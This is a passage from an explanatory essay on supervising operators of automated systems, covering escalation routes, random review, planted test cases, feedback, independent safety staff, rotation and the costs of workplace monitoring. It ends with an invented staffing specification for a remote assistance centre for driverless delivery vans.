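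An escalation route specifies who receives a problem next, how long each person has to respond, and what happens if nobody does. If a vehicle can safely wait 90 seconds and needs 20 of those to pull over, the people on the escalation route have 70 seconds in total to respond.

Toyota's assembly lines are a well-known example. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call the team leader, without needing anyone's permission. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's section, which gives the leader a fixed time to respond. The line then stops unless the leader has dealt with the problem.

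The fallback should be a named person, because people in a group may each leave it to the others to act. That person should also be unlikely to be busy with the same emergency.

Even a clear route may not improve results. In the MERIT trial, published in 2005, researchers randomly chose some of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce emergency teams that staff could call to a deteriorating patient. Staff at those hospitals made emergency calls nearly three times as often as staff at the others, but the hospitals did not have significantly fewer cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Staff often failed to call the team even when a patient met the criteria. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests checking after the event whether reviewers could have changed the outcome, which would reveal routes that do not work in practice.

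Stopping is also expensive, and managers may resent stops that turn out to be unnecessary. If a stop costs $1,000 and an accident costs $1 million, an operator should stop whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.1%. At that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 stops will be unnecessary. A manager who criticises operators for every unnecessary stop is in effect asking them to wait until an accident is much more likely.

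### Random review

Uber's supervisors mostly checked video after someone had reported a problem, so they could find only what others had already noticed. In a planned random review, every piece of work has a known chance of being selected, and the reviewer also records the checks that find nothing wrong.

Supervisors need those clean results to estimate how common a problem is. If a supervisor reviews 300 random cases and finds no lapses, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no lapses in 300 cases only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the supervisor recognises every lapse. Random review is slow to catch one operator's rare lapses, as the calculation for Uber's supervisors showed, but it can measure a whole team's lapse rate fairly quickly.

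*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for research done by AI systems. Companies would sample the work at random and report how much of it had defects and how long the defects took to discover. They would report these figures separately for each level of severity, because in a combined figure a fall in trivial defects could hide a rise in dangerous ones.

Supervisors can also review cases that seem especially risky, but they should keep those results separate, because risky cases will make the work look worse than it is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A supervisor could likewise answer a question before seeing the operator's answer, which would make the check more independent but slower.

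Review after the event mainly takes up the reviewer's time. It can't undo harm, so it works best when people can still correct the mistake. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers.

### Planted test cases

Airports have long tested screeners with planted threats, a method called *threat image projection*. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener raises the alarm, a message reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener examines the bag again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that a message also appears if the screener misses the threat.

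Some of these images are much harder than others, so a screener may score well or badly by luck. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

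| Reliability | Tests needed per screener, average of eight half-years | Tests needed in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 728 |

The numbers follow a standard formula. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes almost four times as many tests. More tests were needed by the end of the study because the average score had risen to around 90%, and a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from excellent ones. Nobody took as many as 728 tests in the last half-year. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, so Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%.

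The scores also predicted how well screeners found real objects. The airport sent people through security with prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found the items in 79% of these covert tests. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding them, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners did better on the planted images than in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of planted threats will probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

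One reason may be that some planted threats look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

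It is less certain that planted tests make people better at finding real threats. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and planting extra ones might help by making targets seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters hidden among similar ones. In one experiment, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly increasing false alarms. In another, students looked for both Ts and Os, and planting only one of the letters did not improve detection of the other.

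Chen and Howe (2016) reported less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared one reader who saw many planted targets with two readers who saw none, using simulated tumours in their second experiment. The planted targets led to more correct detections but also more false alarms. They had apparently made people more willing to report a tumour, but not clearly better at recognising one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

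In the experiments by Becker and colleagues and by Chen and Howe, at least a quarter of the images contained a target, counting planted targets. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, planted threats appeared in only 2.9% of bags. The evidence is therefore stronger for using planted tests to measure operators than for using them to improve them.

Planted tests in a control room should include many kinds of error, since practice on one kind may not help with another. No test should be able to cause a real action, such as a vehicle moving off. In baggage screening, occasional covert tests remain useful because planted images test only the part of the job done at the screen, and because screeners may wrongly relax when the software indicates that a bag contains no planted threat.

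### Individual feedback

People often don't know what they have missed. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 users accepted plausible results without checking them thoroughly and realised this only afterwards. Planted tests and random reviews give supervisors specific mistakes to discuss. The Berlin experiments on shared monitoring suggest that merely expecting individual feedback keeps people checking.

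A 1996 meta-analysis by the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi found that feedback improved performance on average but made it worse in more than a third of cases. They thought feedback was less effective when it drew attention away from the task and toward the person. A supervisor should therefore show an operator the scene and say "you missed the stop arm here", instead of telling them that they rank 40th out of 48.

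### Safety staff outside production

Someone whose job is to meet output targets has a reason to judge a risk acceptable. Safety staff are under less pressure to do so if they report to the chief executive or the board, have their own budget, and don't depend on production managers for pay or promotion. They also need the power to delay changes such as Uber's removal of the second operator.

NASA's experience shows that a separate office is not enough. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, the presidential commission recommended an independent safety office, and NASA set one up. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in 2003, killing seven astronauts, investigators found that safety work across the agency still depended for its funding on the programmes it was supposed to check. They recommended a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule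 or cost.

This evidence comes from organisations that had accidents, so it can't show how often independent safety staff prevent them. Independence also has drawbacks. Safety staff who are far from the work may not know how operators really do it, and production managers may come to think of safety as someone else's job. Experienced operators could spend a year or two on the safety team, as long as their old managers don't decide whether they are promoted during that time.

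### Rotation and manual practice

Attention fades during long periods of watching. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study in which screeners' performance declined after ten minutes when workload was high. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. These intervals don't transfer directly to supervisors, who talk to people and make decisions as well as watch. But the Washington supervisor had been in his position for over two hours, and limiting supervisors' time in position would be a small burden compared with an accident.

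Having too little to do is also a problem. In ERA's *Automation and mental workload*, a briefing from the EU's railway agency, the British rail accident inspector Mark Young discusses two incidents on automated London Underground trains in 2018. In one, an operator started a train without noticing a passenger trapped in the doors, and the train dragged her about 15 metres into a tunnel. In the other, a door fault followed a long quiet period, and the operator drove to the next station with ten doorways open. Young suggests breaking up the monitoring with periods of manual control.

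Supervisors need manual practice as well, so that they can still judge when an operator should take over. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without the machine's help, with planted faults to measure whether the skill remains. This requires extra staff, and information can be lost each time people change position. Supervisors should practise in a simulator or on shifts they are not in charge of. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether such practice makes people better supervisors.

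### Does closer monitoring do more harm than good?

Most of these measures involve recording what operators do. Critics argue that this makes people miserable, damages trust and teaches them to satisfy the measurements instead of doing the job. Two meta-analyses of electronic monitoring at work partly support the critics. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73. The figures below are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An asterisk marks those that differ reliably from zero.

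| Monitoring and... | 2022 analysis | 2020 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10* | −0.02 |
| Stress | 0.11* | 0.19* |
| Feeling that privacy has been invaded | Not studied | 0.34* |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly | 0.09* | Not studied |

These effects are mostly small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored staff had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. The benefits also look small. Ravid and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.11) between monitoring and performance on core tasks, but a later, larger version of their analysis found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

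Most of this research is about monitoring for productivity, such as counting calls in a call centre, so it doesn't show whether monitoring prevents rare accidents. The effect of monitoring may depend on its purpose. In the 2020 analysis, the correlation between monitoring and task performance was 0.20 when employers monitored for safety or administrative reasons, 0.08 when they monitored to appraise or control staff, and −0.05 when they gave no reason. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these differences are only suggestive.

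How employers monitor workers also seems to affect how much harm the monitoring does. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, though it was stressful whatever form it took. Siegel and colleagues found that the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 when workers had performance targets and −0.08 when they did not.

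In their results, the correlation with stress was 0.27 when the monitoring system gave feedback and −0.02 when it did not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use feedback to keep operators checking. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, but the safest response is to give feedback in conversation and about particular cases, not through a screen that constantly scores people.

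Monitoring may be stressful even when it is meant to support workers and they have a say in it. Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed blue-collar workers in 29 German organisations. More monitoring was associated with more stress, and they found no evidence that a supportive purpose, a supervisor who consulted staff or an influential works council weakened the link. A survey of this size could have missed a modest benefit, but employers shouldn't assume that explaining the monitoring will make workers comfortable with it.

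Gaming is easier to limit. Operators have less reason to manipulate a figure if their pay doesn't depend on it, and several figures are harder to manipulate than one. For example, if an operator overrode recommendations only to improve one figure, a random review of their decisions would reveal the bad ones. Gaube and colleagues also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, so managers may need to remove an old target before they add a new check.

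The objection is therefore a good reason to monitor less of each person, but not to stop checking the work. A supervisor can get much of the information that matters by reviewing a few decisions per shift, without recording an operator's face for eight hours. A camera may still be justified where inattention can kill within seconds, as in a test car.

### A specification for a remote assistance centre

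This centre and its numbers are invented for illustration. The centre advises 960 driverless delivery vans. When a van's software is too uncertain to proceed, the van stops and sends a request with a suggested answer, which an operator accepts or overrides. Each van sends a request every 40 minutes on average, and each request takes an operator 45 seconds to answer.

A shift has 48 operators and lasts eight hours. Each operator is available to answer requests for six of those hours, so on average 36 are available at once. They receive 1,440 requests an hour, or 40 each, which keeps them busy half the time and leaves spare capacity for requests that arrive together.

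| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Supervisors** | Nine per shift. Six each oversee a group of eight operators, while three are off the floor. Each spends two hours on the floor, then one hour off it. |
| **Manager** | Sets staffing and procedures, but may not overrule a stop. Needs the safety officer's agreement to add vans or remove staff. |
| **Safety officer** | Reports to the chief executive and has a separate budget. A deputy is on call at all times. |
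| **Display** | Oldest request, open tasks and time since a break for each operator, unresolved alarms by severity. |
| **Random review** | Five requests per operator per shift, about 2% of the total. A supervisor from another group answers each one before seeing the operator's answer. |
| **Planted tests** | Two saved scenes per operator per shift. The software never sends the answer to a van. Nobody sees an individual score until the operator has taken 100 tests, which takes 50 shifts. |
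| **Authority to stop** | An operator may stop any van at once, and all vans in a district if the supervisor doesn't reply within 30 seconds. A supervisor may stop the whole fleet. Restarting a district or the fleet requires a supervisor and the safety officer or deputy. |
| **Escalation** | Operators have 20 seconds to take a request. It then goes to the group's supervisor for 25 seconds, and to a named off-floor supervisor for another 25. If nobody has answered after 70 seconds, the van pulls over, which takes up to 20 seconds. |
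| **Feedback** | A private 15-minute conversation with each operator every week, about specific cases. |
| **Manual practice** | Each supervisor works one shift a month as an operator and answers some saved scenes without the van's suggestion. |
| **Limits on monitoring** | The centre records requests and answers, but not faces or keystrokes. Operators can see their own records. Honest mistakes lead to training, not discipline. |

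The off-floor supervisors provide 24 hours of work per shift. Breaks take nine hours and reviews take 12 (240 reviews at three minutes each), which leaves three for feedback. This arrangement requires three more supervisors than the centre would need just to watch the floor.

The centre could introduce the scheme in three of the six groups first and compare them with the others for six months, using these measures:

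| Measure | Aim | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in random reviews | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | The safety team repeats a tenth of the reviews |
| Planted errors caught | 80% to 90% | Above 90%, the safety team replaces the easiest tests |
| Requests unanswered after 70 seconds | Every van pulls over safely | The safety team investigates each case, whatever the average |
| Supervisors' response to urgent calls | 95% within 30 seconds | The safety team makes unannounced test calls |
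| Operators' stress and resignations | No worse than in the other groups | An outside organisation runs an anonymous survey |
| Reports of near misses | No target | A target for fewer reports would encourage silence |
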